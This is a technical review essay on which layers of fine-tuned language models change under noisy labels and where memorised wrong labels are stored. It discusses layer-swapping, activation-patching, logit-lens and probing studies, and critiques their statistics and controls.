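Billa compares a model before and after fine-tuning, whereas the noise study compares two fine-tuned models. By the triangle inequality, two fine-tuned models can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the original. When Billa trained GPT-2 medium to predict the next word, its hidden states moved by 0.045 at a quarter of its depth and 0.795 at the output. Two runs that each moved this far could differ by at most 0.09 at the earlier layer, but by as much as the maximum of 1.41 at the output. The early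 layers would therefore be very similar even if the runs had learned completely different things. Wrong labels could still make early layers move further than clean training does, which researchers could check by comparing both fine-tuned models with the pretrained one.

Ordinary training runs can also differ more in deeper layers. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2023) compares separate BERT models and reports distances of about 0.02 between their hidden states in the first six layers, rising to more than 0.06 in the last six.

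Ordinary variation between runs can't explain the size of the effect in the noise study, since CKA was much higher between clean models with different seeds than between clean and noisy ones. But the extra difference could appear mostly in late layers even if noise has no special effect on task-specific layers. This would happen if wrong labels simply make the weights move further and any large movement mostly changes late layers.

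Billa's results on different objectives make this plausible. He estimated each objective's distance from pretraining by comparing the gradients the two produce at the last layer before fine-tuning. In eight of nine models, more distant objectives tended to have steeper slopes. The steepest average slope in BERT-base, 1.09, was for judging whether one sentence follows another. BERT's pretrained head predicted "yes" for 88% of the inputs although the labels were balanced, so it repeated the same confident mistake and the gradients pointed in largely the same direction. Flipped labels also produce strong gradients when a model is confident, but the gradients from correct labels oppose them.

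### Giving every layer the same relative step

To test whether late layers change more only because they receive larger updates, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step. Let W be the weights of one layer and ΔW the change that the optimiser has just made. The control replaces ΔW with

ΔW′ = τ × (‖W‖/‖ΔW‖) × ΔW,

where τ is 0.001. Every layer then changes by 0.1% of the size of its weights, in the direction the optimiser chose. For example, if two layers both have weights of size 100 and updates of size 0.5 and 0.01, both updates become 0.1. The embeddings and other parameters outside the layers form one more group with the same ratio.

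The table shows the slope under standard training, then the slope with equal steps. In sequential models, the feed-forward part of a layer receives the output of the attention part, while in parallel models both parts receive the same input. GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 are sequential.

| Model | Type | Word prediction | Hidden spans | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
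| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 sequential cases. Billa counts two of eight parallel cases as surviving, which treats Pythia's slope of 0.02 on hidden spans as a collapse. But he counts the same slope as surviving when he reports that 7 of 8 slopes survived for word prediction and hidden spans in the four left-to-right models. It is simpler to say that the slope survived clearly in CodeGen and disappeared in Pythia.

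The difference between the two types also depends on model size. For next-word prediction with equal steps, the slope fell from 0.30 in OPT-125m to 0.10 in OPT-1.3B, but rose from zero in Pythia-160m to 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B. Billa describes the gap between the types as narrowing, but by these numbers it reverses. Two sizes of each model are too few to tell what would happen in a model as large as Llama-2-7B.

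The negative slopes for SimCSE and Barlow Twins are weak evidence about late layers. According to Billa, these objectives give the early layers of left-to-right models almost no gradient, so the equal-step control enlarges updates that are mostly noise. With SimCSE, the change in OPT's hidden states at the first depth was 0.009 under standard training and 1.19 with equal steps. The control had disrupted the whole network, so the slope mainly reflected which depth was slightly less disrupted. Pythia's slope for word prediction was zero even though the amount of change varied with depth, rising from 0.37 to 0.96 in the middle and falling to 0.48 at the output.

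The positive slopes rule out larger relative steps as the whole explanation, but they don't establish that late layers change because they contain the task. The control equalises the relative size of each step, not the total distance a layer moves. Over 15,625 steps, as in the larger models, a layer whose steps pointed in random directions would drift by only about 12.5% of the size of its weights, while one whose steps pointed in similar directions could move many times further. Changes can also accumulate through the network. If each layer added an unrelated change of the same size and no later layer removed it, the total would grow with the square root of depth and be 3.5 times as large after 12 layers as after one.

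GPT-2 medium's row is the most relevant to the noise study. Its slope for word prediction persisted under the control, so change can concentrate near the output without wrong labels or larger updates to late layers. Billa didn't test classification with human labels or apply the control to LoRA.

### The layer that changes most and the layer responsible

The layer with the largest change may not be the one that causes a wrong answer. Suppose noisy training alters only the weights of layer 5, which shifts the hidden state by 0.1, and each of the next 20 layers enlarges the shift by 20%. At layer 25 the shift is 3.8, although layers 6 to 25 have the same weights as in the clean model. CKA and cosine similarity could both be lowest at layer 25, but restoring layer 5's clean weights would remove the entire difference.

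Freezing some layers during fine-tuning can show which changes matter. When Merchant and colleagues froze BERT's lower layers, accuracy on MNLI didn't drop much unless the freeze reached the last two layers, so in that case the layers that changed most were also sufficient for learning the task. Billa got a different result with SimCSE, where BERT-base and Mamba came within 5% of the full model's loss only when every layer could change. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because BERT's SimCSE losses in a related experiment were only about 0.001, and 5% of that is negligible.

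Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, tested the distinction by adding typos, scanning errors and similar faults to school mathematics problems at inference, with the models' weights fixed. Their results therefore concern how a model processes faulty input, not what it learns from wrong labels.

At each depth, the researchers measured sensitivity as one minus the cosine similarity between the averaged hidden states for the clean and faulty versions of a problem. To measure causal responsibility, they copied the clean hidden state into the faulty run at one layer (activation patching) and counted how many failed problems the model then solved. To measure how well training at each depth could repair these failures, they trained small LoRA adapters on a few neighboring layers at a time.

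Patching is informative only if it can restore the right answers, so they required that patching every layer at once fix at least 80% of the failures. Two of the five main models met this threshold.

| Model | Recovery from patching all layers | Correlation of sensitivity and causal responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 |
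| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 |

Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama-3. These were generally not the layers that differed most between clean and faulty input.

The correlations are less certain than they look. Neighboring layers have similar values, and Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. They report p-values below 0.001 for both models, but with five independent values, even a perfect negative rank correlation would have a two-sided p-value of 0.017.

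Patching may also work better in early layers regardless of what is wrong with the model. In a 32-layer model, patching a clean state into layer 2 gives the next 30 layers clean input, while patching layer 30 helps only two. In Llama-3, sensitivity grows with depth, so the negative correlation could arise just because the benefit of patching shrinks with depth. This explanation fits Phi-3.5 less easily, because the paper describes its sensitivity as largest in the early layers and lower by the end. That pattern could still produce a negative correlation if sensitivity spiked briefly at the start and then rose gradually.

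The adapters helped little at any position. On the deepest layers, they changed average accuracy on faulty input by 0.2 points in Phi-3.5, 0.3 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.1 in Llama-3. At the worst positions, they lowered it by 5.3, 7.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The researchers propose that an early adapter disturbs all the computation after it, even on clean input. They say adapters do the most damage on the layers that patching identifies, but in Phi-3.5, adapters on layers 0–4 and 5–9 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.9 points, compared with 5.3 on layers 10–14.

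Despite these weaknesses, the experiment shows why a similarity curve alone can't identify the layers responsible for an error. For label noise, the corresponding intervention is to swap layers or hidden states between a model fine-tuned on clean labels and one fine-tuned on noisy labels, then see which answers change.

### Separating the effect of wrong labels from ordinary change

A test of whether noise acts on particular layers has to begin with the difference that remains after subtracting ordinary variation between runs. If D(ℓ) is the average distance between two models at layer ℓ, such as 1 − CKA, the excess is

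E(ℓ) = D_clean–noisy(ℓ) − D_clean–clean(ℓ).

Estimating each term requires several runs, and the two models in each pair should have different seeds. The second term subtracts the variation between seeds, which is absent when a clean and a noisy model share a seed.

In the noise study's Llama-2 runs, subtracting the change seen in clean fine-tuning probably wouldn't much alter which layers change most. If the clean models' CKA was at least 0.89 in every layer, the noisy models' CKA was at least 0.47 lower wherever it was 0.42 or less, and differed little from the clean models' in the early layers, where it was very high.

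Matching update sizes is the more important missing control, because noisy training may move the weights further than clean training. At each step, researchers could rescale every layer's update in the noisy run to the size of the same layer's update in a clean run. This would remove the difference in step size without enlarging the noisy updates in early layers, which Billa's control did. A second pair of runs could then use Billa's method of equal steps in every layer to test whether the excess still rises with depth. With LoRA, update size should be divided by the size of the frozen matrix W₀, because the correction BA normally starts at zero.

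Matched steps can still add up to different total distances, so the experiment should also record how far each layer ends up from its pretrained weights. It would also be useful to train a clean model at a higher learning rate until its late layers differ from those of other clean models as much as a noisy model's late layers do. If its early and middle layers also differed as much as the noisy model's, the depth pattern would not be specific to wrong labels. If the noisy model differed more at some middle layer, that layer would be a good first one to exchange between the two models.

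## Which layers memorise flipped labels in twelve classification tasks

Several teams have swapped layers between networks, or reset layers to earlier weights, to find out where a network stores memorised wrong labels. Experiments on image classifiers first pointed to the last few layers. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested this on language models and found that memorisation involved many layers, often starting with the early ones. This seems to conflict with the changes seen in the late layers of GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2.

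### The debate over image classifiers

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They reassigned some of the labels at random and trained until the networks reproduced nearly all of them, or for 1,000 passes through the data. At each layer, they calculated how easily flat boundaries could separate the classes, once with the mislabelled images grouped by their random labels and once with them grouped by their true labels.

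In the early layers, the images still clustered by true class after the network had memorised the random labels. In the last few layers, the classes defined by the random labels abruptly became easier to separate and the true classes became harder to separate. Vanishing gradients didn't explain this, because the gradients in the early layers became small only well after memorisation.

The team then took a fully trained VGG-16 network and reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer brought accuracy on test images to more than 90% of the highest level reached during training, even though the three linear layers above it kept their final weights. Stephenson and colleagues concluded that early layers learn general features and memorisation happens mostly in the deeper layers.

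Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, challenged this view. They trained two convolutional networks and a vision transformer on image sets with 10% wrong labels. When they rewound the final layers to their weights from earlier in training, the networks still gave most of the mislabelled training images their wrong labels. The layers that mattered for memorising wrong labels differed between architectures, and they also mattered for correctly labelled images.

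The two rewinding results contradict each other less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes. Stephenson and colleagues emphasise a gain in test accuracy, while Maini and colleagues measured whether the network still reproduced the wrong training labels. Rewinding a late layer could improve a network's accuracy on new images without erasing most of what it had memorised. The two studies also used different networks and noise rates.

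Maini and colleagues also reset individual layers to their initial random weights, froze the rest of the network, and retrained the reset layer on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels after this retraining. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to reproduce those labels.

If the wrong labels don't return, that proves little, because the retrained layer may have contained part of the memory, or it may have settled on a different solution that fits the correctly labelled images equally well. When the fifth layer of a network for handwritten digits was retrained, accuracy on the wrong labels first exceeded 70% and then fell below 10%. This shows that some weights for that layer preserved the memory, but further training moved away from them.

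A search for the individual units responsible gave a similar result. On average, switching off about five units was enough to change the answer for a mislabelled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. These units were scattered over several layers, mostly the same ones for both kinds of image.

### Four 12-layer language models and 12 tasks

Dankers and Titov wanted to know whether language models store wrong labels in late layers, as image classifiers seemed to. Earlier studies of language models had often emphasised lower layers, but they had mostly examined memorised facts and passages of text. The difference could therefore have come from what was memorised rather than from the type of model, so Dankers and Titov used mislabelled examples, as the image studies had.

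| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Language understanding | WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?), RTE (does one text follow from another?), MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?), CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) |
| Sentiment | SST-2 and SST-5 (film reviews with two or five labels), Emotion (tweets) |
| Hate speech | ImplicitHate (tweets), Stormfront (forum posts) |
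| Topic | Reuters (news), TREC (questions) |

The experiments used four models, BERT-base, OPT-125m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m, each fine-tuned separately on each task. All four have 12 layers and about 85 million weights outside the embeddings. In each training set, 15% of the examples had a wrong label, drawn at random from the other labels. Training lasted 50 passes through the data, well beyond what the models needed to perform well on new data, to make them memorise the wrong labels. A model that learned every correct label and none of the wrong ones would reach a training accuracy of 85%, and these models exceeded 99%.

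For each noisy model, Dankers and Titov trained a clean model on the original labels with the same random seed. They repeated the main experiments with three seeds. The input embeddings stayed frozen, so any memorisation had to occur in the layers above them.

### Four ways to look for memorisation

Layer swapping replaces a run of layers in the noisy model with the same layers from the clean model. The memorisation error is the share of mislabelled training examples that no longer get their wrong label after the swap. The researchers tried every run of 1 to 12 layers, 78 in all, and scaled the results so that replacing all 12 layers gives an error of 1. They also checked that the mixed models still worked on correctly labelled examples, where the average error was only 0.3%.

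Layer retraining resets a run of layers to their pretrained weights, freezes the others, and trains the reset layers for five passes on the correctly labelled 85% of the data. As in the image experiment, a layer is redundant if the model still predicts the wrong labels after that layer is retrained.

The two methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone. In swapping, the clean model was trained on the mislabelled examples with their original labels and may have memorised those labels, so its layers could overwrite a wrong memory with a right one. Retraining avoids this by leaving those examples out, but it can find a solution that loses the memory for unrelated reasons.

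Forgetting gradients estimate how much each layer would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels. The researchers computed the gradient that would increase the loss on those labels and summed its absolute values in each layer. They did this soon after the model had fitted the training data, because the gradients become uninformative later. For BERT, the raw values were larger in the last layers even when the model was frozen. The researchers corrected for this by using the frozen model's gradients as a reference and subtracting the values for correctly labelled examples.

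The fourth method trains a probe on each layer's hidden states to predict whether a training example had a wrong label. The probe has a hidden layer of its own, so it can detect patterns that a linear probe would miss. If the probe score rises from 0.5 at layer 4 to 0.6 at layer 5, the method attributes the increase to layer 5.

### Forcing memorisation into two known layers

To test the methods, Dankers and Titov built models in which they knew where the memorisation had occurred. They fine-tuned all the layers on RTE, but trained only two of them on a second task with wrong labels: layers 1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12. They then checked whether the layer with the highest score was one of those two. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time.

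Swapping and retraining almost always picked a correct layer. Probing and gradients did so just over 60% of the time, and for Pythia, gradients were barely more accurate than guessing. The later conclusions therefore rest mainly on swapping and retraining.

The control suits those two methods unusually well, as the researchers acknowledge, because it confines memorisation to whole layers and both methods replace whole layers. But it shows that the methods can detect concentrated memorisation. If one or two layers had held most of the wrong labels in the main experiment, swapping those layers should have revealed it.

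### No single layer holds the wrong labels

When every layer could learn from the wrong labels, replacing one layer had little effect. In most combinations of model and task, the memorisation error stayed below 15% even for the layer with the largest effect. Dankers and Titov had to replace 7 to 10 consecutive layers to fully undo the memorisation in OPT on RTE and SST-2. Early layers mattered most for RTE, while the very first and middle layers mattered most for SST-2.

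These results show that no single layer is necessary, but they don't show that every layer contributes. If layers 3 and 9 could each produce a wrong label without the other, swapping only one of them would not remove the wrong label, and the shortest run of consecutive layers that includes both would be seven layers long. The researchers swapped only consecutive layers, so they couldn't distinguish two separate copies of a memory from one that extends over seven layers. Swapping pairs of distant layers would help to distinguish them.

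To compare tasks, they calculated a center of gravity for each model and task,

C = Σᵢ αᵢ × i,

where i is the layer number and αᵢ is the layer's share of the total score. For swapping and retraining, a layer's score is the average memorisation error over the runs that include it. The centers were close to the middle of the network but generally leaned towards the earlier layers, most clearly for the language-understanding tasks. The models largely agreed on the order of the tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 between pairs of models under retraining.

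Dankers and Titov say the centres are close to the middle because memorisation isn't confined to individual layers. But the averaging would pull the centre inwards even if one layer did all the memorising. If layer 1 held every wrong label, each run that included layer 1 would have an error of 1. Some of that error would be attributed to layers 2 and 3 because they share many of those runs, and the centre would be 4.3 instead of 1. If layer 12 held every wrong label, the centre would be 8.7. The possible range is therefore much narrower than 1 to 12, and a small difference between tasks can reflect a larger difference in where memorisation occurs. The small effect of replacing one layer is better evidence against a single location.

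The gradients mostly gave the same results as swapping and retraining, while probing gave more weight to deeper layers. One reason may be that a layer can make mislabelled examples easier to recognise, which probing detects, without being needed to produce their wrong labels.

### Following an example from one class to another

Dankers and Titov used a centroid analysis to show how the hidden states of mislabelled examples change across layers. At each layer, they computed the average hidden state, or centroid, of each of two classes. They drew a line through the two centroids and found each example's position along it.

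Dankers (2025), in *Memorisation meets compositionality in natural language processing*, gives the example of training a model to label "I love that you found a new job" as negative. Let h be this sentence's hidden state, and let c₊ and c₋ be the positive and negative centroids. Its position is

t = (h − c₋)·(c₊ − c₋) / |c₊ − c₋|²,

which is 1 at the positive centroid and 0 at the negative one. As a made-up case with two dimensions, suppose that at layer 6 the centroids are (3, 1) and (−3, 1) and the sentence is at (0.9, 4). Then t = (3.9 × 6)/36 = 0.65, so the sentence is still closer to its true class.

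In the following layers it might move to 0.52, 0.40, 0.27 and so on, until it reaches about 0 at layer 12 and the model answers "negative". It crosses the midpoint at layer 8. The researchers average the mislabelled examples and define the crossing as the first layer where that average is closer to the assigned class than to the true one.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the mislabelled examples moved gradually. This makes two separate copies of the memory less likely, since a layer that could produce the wrong label by itself should cause a sudden jump. But the analysis follows group averages, which can move smoothly even if each example jumps at a different layer. Dankers and Titov say that memorisation may be more localised for individual examples.

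The projection also discards most of the hidden state. In the made-up case, the sentence is three units away from the line, but t doesn't include that distance. In early layers, the two centroids can be so close together that dividing by the distance between them makes t unreliable. This happened with Pythia on CoLA, where the results were hard to interpret. The researchers use the analysis to explain their interventions, not as a separate way to locate memorisation.

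For OPT, they also swapped layers. Replacing the bottom six layers with clean ones kept the mislabelled examples from moving to the wrong class in every task, while replacing the top six did so in only a few. In WiC, RTE and MRPC, the examples' hidden states already resembled the wrong class by the time they reached the clean upper layers.

That limits what we can conclude from the finding that early layers matter more. Replacing them works better because it stops the movement before it has gone far, so early layers don't necessarily store more of the wrong labels than late ones. Activation patching had the same problem.

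### Tasks that generalise well are memorised later

The crossing came early in many of the language-understanding tasks and late in TREC and Reuters. Dankers and Titov compared it with how well the models generalised. To measure this, they trained on a random half of the data and tested on the other half, 30 times. The generalisation score is the share of test examples for which the model gave the target label a higher probability than guessing would.

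Across all models and tasks, the rank correlation between this score and the crossing was 0.75, so the better a model handled new examples of a task, the later its mislabelled training examples tended to cross to the wrong class. The correlation was 0.88 for BERT, 0.94 for both OPT and GPT-Neo, and 0.72 for Pythia. The center of gravity correlated less strongly with the score, at 0.56.

A possible explanation is that a model without a good general rule has to memorise correct labels too, so it would treat correct and wrong labels in much the same way from the early layers on. A model with a good rule would first process a mislabelled example like any other, and later layers would have to move it away from its true class. The probing results fit this explanation. Probes had particular trouble telling mislabelled examples from correct ones in the language-understanding tasks. But for SST-2,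 TREC and Reuters, other probes recovered the true label more easily than the wrong one in the lower layers, and the wrong label became easier to recover only in higher layers, which resembles overriding.

The correlations come from only 12 tasks, which differ in more than difficulty. For example, most tasks with late crossings had more than two labels. To test whether this mattered, the researchers reduced five of these tasks to their two most common classes and trained again with one seed. The crossing moved 0.85 layers earlier on average but still came well after the crossing in the language-understanding tasks, so the number of labels is probably not the main cause. The tasks also differ in text length and training set size (about 2,500 to 16,000 examples), and the researchers didn't vary either in this experiment.

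The correlation may help to explain the older findings for image classifiers, since we would expect a network that generalises well to memorise in its late layers. But the image networks started from random weights, while the language models were pretrained, so differences between the two groups could come from pretraining as easily as from the type of data. The explanation also fits poorly with the digit classifiers of Maini and colleagues, which scored 99% on new images even though memorisation didn't appear to be confined to their last layers.

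### Larger models and other kinds of memory

Dankers and Titov repeated the swapping experiment on OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers, with one noisy and one clean model per task. Memorisation was again gradual, and the tasks came in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between OPT-1.3B's crossings and those of the smaller models. But the middle layers mattered most, and the lowest layers mattered much less than in the 12-layer models. The conclusion that early layers matter more therefore doesn't automatically apply to larger models, and a 32-layer model such as Llama-2-7B could differ again.

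Later work supports the view that memorisation is spread across layers, but doesn't settle which layers matter most. In her 2025 thesis, which includes a revised version of the study, Dankers again concludes that models implement memorisation over a range of layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examines text that Pythia-1B can recite word for word. It reports that memorisation involves the whole model, but that memorised passages are most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training. It also reports that training changed the input embeddings most. Dankers and Titov froze the embeddings in their models, so their experiment couldn't show whether embeddings help to store wrong labels.

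Other studies of recited text disagree about which layers are responsible. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes two that emphasise lower layers and a third that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest ones. These results could be compatible, because switching off late attention may only stop the model from outputting text that earlier layers have already retrieved. Reciting a passage differs from attaching a wrong label to a review. For wrong labels in a reasoning task, *Reason to Rote* (2025) attributes memorisation to small shifts in higher-layer neurons.

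### Comparison with the late-layer finding

The conflict with *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* mostly disappears once one considers what each study measured.

| | Dankers and Titov | *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* |
|---|---|---|
| Examples studied | Mislabelled training examples | Clean test examples |
| Share of wrong labels | 15% | 20–40% |
| Passes through the data | 50 | Mostly 2 or 3, but 10 and 30 in two translation settings |
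| Main evidence | Replacing and retraining layers | Similarity, probes and logit lens |
| Main finding | Memorisation across many layers, with more effect from early ones in 12-layer models | Largest differences usually in late layers |

A model can memorise the wrong label of one review without changing how it processes other reviews. Maini and colleagues switched off the few units responsible for a model's answer on a single training image. This reduced accuracy on the other training images less when the image was mislabelled than when it was correctly labelled. If language models also store wrong labels in units that matter less for other examples, their early layers could contain part of the memory while CKA on new reviews stays close to 1.

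The length of training also matters, because a model may have memorised few of its wrong labels after two or three passes through the data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* doesn't report how many wrong labels its models reproduced. The models' errors on test reviews must come from something that carries over to new text, such as lower confidence or a distorted rule, and that doesn't have to arise in the layers that store individual examples.

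In the centroid analysis, mislabelled examples move further from their true class as they pass through the layers. A similarity measure would therefore tend to find the largest gap near the output, even for these examples. However, replacing the bottom half of the network prevents the gap more reliably.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* proposes that noise mainly affects the layers with the most task information. Dankers and Titov cite earlier research on BERT that placed topic classification around layer 4 or 5 and inference between sentences around layer 11. Under the proposal, the models should therefore have memorised wrong labels in later layers for RTE, an inference task, than for the topic tasks, but they memorised them in earlier layers. The proposal may still hold for errors on new text, but it fails as a general rule about where models learn wrong labels.

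GPT-2 would suit a direct test of this, since it has 12 layers and is about the same size as the models that Dankers and Titov used. Researchers could take a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on sentiment data with some wrong labels and replace its lower or upper six layers with those of a clean model, fine-tuned on correct labels. They could then test both mixtures on the mislabelled training reviews and on new reviews. If clean lower layers removed the memorised labels but only clean upper layers improved the answers on new reviews, the two effects of wrong labels would occur in different layers of the same model.

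## Models that memorise a wrong answer and still compute the right one

Replacing layers shows which parts of a network a memorised label depends on, but not what the network computes before it produces that label. A model trained to call one cheerful review negative might compute the wrong answer directly from the words. Or it might first classify the review as positive, then override that answer in a later layer. Overriding is plausible because models tend to learn correct labels before wrong ones, so a model that has already learned a general rule could keep applying it after memorising the exceptions.

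### Fitting, settling and memorising

Earlier research had found that neural networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022) tested this on BERT in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned it to recognise the names of people, places and other entities in CoNLL03, a standard dataset, after randomly permuting up to 50% of the training labels.

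BERT's training went through three phases. In the fitting phase, scores on the training and validation data rose quickly. In the settling phase, both scores stayed almost level, and BERT gave mislabelled training words their correct labels. With 30% wrong labels, the validation score in this phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. In the memorisation phase, BERT learned more of the wrong labels with each pass through the data, and its validation score fell.

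BERT learned most examples in the first passes and almost nothing new in the third and fourth, whatever the share of wrong labels. After four passes, the mislabelled examples still had much higher losses than the others, so the researchers could find them by splitting the losses into two groups. With 10% wrong labels, 92% of the examples they flagged were mislabelled, and they caught 96% of the wrong labels. With 50% wrong labels, the figures were 99% and 97%.

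Tänzer and colleagues attribute the settling phase mostly to pretraining. A BERT model trained from random weights had no such phase and learned the wrong labels continuously, while two other pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, went through the same three phases as pretrained BERT. Pretraining doesn't always produce a settling phase, though, since an image classifier pretrained on photographs began memorising wrong labels as soon as they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10.

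The pace at which BERT memorised wrong labels makes it more likely that GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 had memorised few of theirs in runs of only two or three passes through the training data, although the learning rates and tasks differed from BERT's.

The BERT study's noise experiments track scores, losses and predictions, none of which shows what happened to the hidden states. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* nevertheless cites the study as showing that mislabelled examples drift in embedding space during memorisation.

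### When wrong labels come first

Networks can also learn wrong answers before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small two-layer networks on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The networks memorised wrong answers slightly faster than they learned correct ones, especially when wrong answers were rare. They became able to solve new problems much later.

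Liu and Lu attribute this to using the whole training set for every update. The few wrong examples then push the weights in the same direction each time, and each of them gets a larger share of the improvement than a correct example. With small batches, the wrong examples change from one update to the next, so this advantage should weaken or disappear.

They also report the effect in a classifier of handwritten digits, but that evidence is doubtful. After one pass, the classifier reproduced 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. A network that had memorised nothing would produce almost the same numbers by chance. If it missed the true digit 97.1% of the time and the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, it would match 97.1/9 = 10.8% of the wrong labels. This objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic networks, where chance matches would stay below 1%.

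### Addition and two-hop questions with wrong answers

*Reason to Rote*, by Yupei Du and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the internals of models that have memorised wrong answers. They trained small transformers from random weights on two tasks, each with an exact rule. The correct answer to every mislabelled example was therefore known, and a model could produce the wrong label only by memorising it.

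In four-digit addition, a model receives a problem such as "3536+4028=" and writes the sum. The training set had 40,000 problems. In the main experiment, 5% of them had a random wrong answer that differed from the correct one in every digit, so even partly correct arithmetic could not help the model produce it. The model had four layers and hidden states of 256 numbers.

The other task uses invented people. Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, so the answer to the two-hop question "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen. The researchers call Drew the bridge entity. The training text contains 800 single facts of this kind, each worded five ways, and 6,400 two-hop questions with answers. Another 1,600 questions tested whether the model could combine facts in new ways. Again, 5% of the training answers were wrong in the main experiment. This task needed a model with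 eight layers. Results were similar with noise rates of 2% and 10% for addition and 10% for the two-hop questions.

By the end of training, the models reproduced almost all the wrong answers and were also nearly perfect on new problems. The addition model, however, first solved the mislabelled problems correctly. Its accuracy on them, measured against the true sums, reached about 100% by step 4,000 and began to drop only after step 5,000, when the model started to memorise the wrong answers. With 2,048 problems per step, it had been trained on each wrong answer about 205 times by step 4,000 and was still giving the right one. The two-hop model also gave correct answers before memorising the wrong ones, but never for all the mislabelled questions.

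Before memorisation, accuracy on the mislabelled problems closely matched accuracy on new ones, so the model seems to have treated both the same way. These models started from random weights, as did the BERT model that had no settling phase. A long delay before memorisation therefore doesn't require pretraining, at least when the task has an exact rule.

### One addition problem, layer by layer

For the problem 3536 + 4028, the training data gave 6108 instead of the correct 7564. The model chooses the first digit of its answer at the equals sign, so the researchers applied the logit lens there. They focused on the first digit because it largely determines the rest. When they supplied the correct first digit for a memorised problem, the model completed the correct answer with almost perfect accuracy, although it had never seen that answer in training.

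The table shows how often the lens ranked each digit first on the memorised problems. The layers are numbered from 0, so layer 3 is the last.

| First digit | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (7 in the example) | about 50% | about 0% |
| Memorised (6 in the example) | about 10% | about 100% |

At layer 2, the lens gives the memorised digit hardly more often than chance. If it gives the correct digit half the time and its other answers are spread evenly over the seven remaining possibilities, it will give the memorised one 7% of the time. The wrong answer therefore appears almost entirely in the last layer, which in this report's terms overrides the correct digit.

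The 50% may overstate how much of the sum the model has computed by layer 2. Adding only the leading digits of 3536 and 4028 gives 7, the correct first digit, but this shortcut fails for 3536 + 4628 = 8164, where the later digits carry a 1. About half of random problems have such a carry, so a layer that had added only the leading digits would also score about 50%. The researchers cite this shortcut as a reason to use the lens instead of a trained probe, since a probe could learn it from its training labels. But layer 2 could also have computed only the shortcut. Scoring the lens separately on problems with and without a carry would show whether this is the case. Either way, layer 2 has done part of the real addition on a problem where the model's final answer is the memorised one.

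For the two-hop questions, the researchers trained linear probes to identify the correct person from the model's hidden states on memorised questions. At layer 5, the probe was right more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing among 20 people. The memorised answer became easier to read from layer 4 onward, while the correct answer to new questions became easier to read from layer 2.

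The probe may get some answers right by learning the second fact itself, rather than by reading the answer from the model's hidden state. There are only 400 second-hop facts, and 20 questions depend on each. With 320 mislabelled questions, 256 for training the probe and 64 for testing it, about 46% of the test questions would share their second fact with a training question. For such a question, a hidden state that contained only "Drew" and "crush" could be enough for the probe to answer "Helen". That would still show that the model takes the first step of the reasoning, but not that it reaches the right answer. Interventions on the model give better evidence, because they test which information the memorised answer depends on.

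### Activation patching and overlapping circuits

The researchers used activation patching to measure how much one component contributes to an answer, copying its output from a run on a second problem into a run on the first. If ℓ is the average logit of the first problem's answer in each run, the score is

F = (ℓ_patched − ℓ_other)/(ℓ_original − ℓ_other).

Suppose the logit is 10 in the original run, 2 in the other run and 4 after patching. Then F, which the researchers call faithfulness, is 0.25. Copying this one output removed three-quarters of the difference between the runs, so the component matters a great deal. A score near 1 would mean that it hardly matters.

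Testing each connection between components in this way would take many runs. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each connection's signal by the gradient of the output with respect to that signal. The researchers kept enough of the most important connections to preserve between 90% and 99% of the original behaviour. These connections form a circuit, a small part of the network that can do most of the task. The researchers extracted one circuit for new problems with correct answers and another for memorised wrong answers.

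The circuits overlapped substantially, and the circuit for correct answers often lay entirely inside the one for memorised answers. *Reason to Rote* interprets this to mean that memorisation builds on the mechanisms for reasoning.

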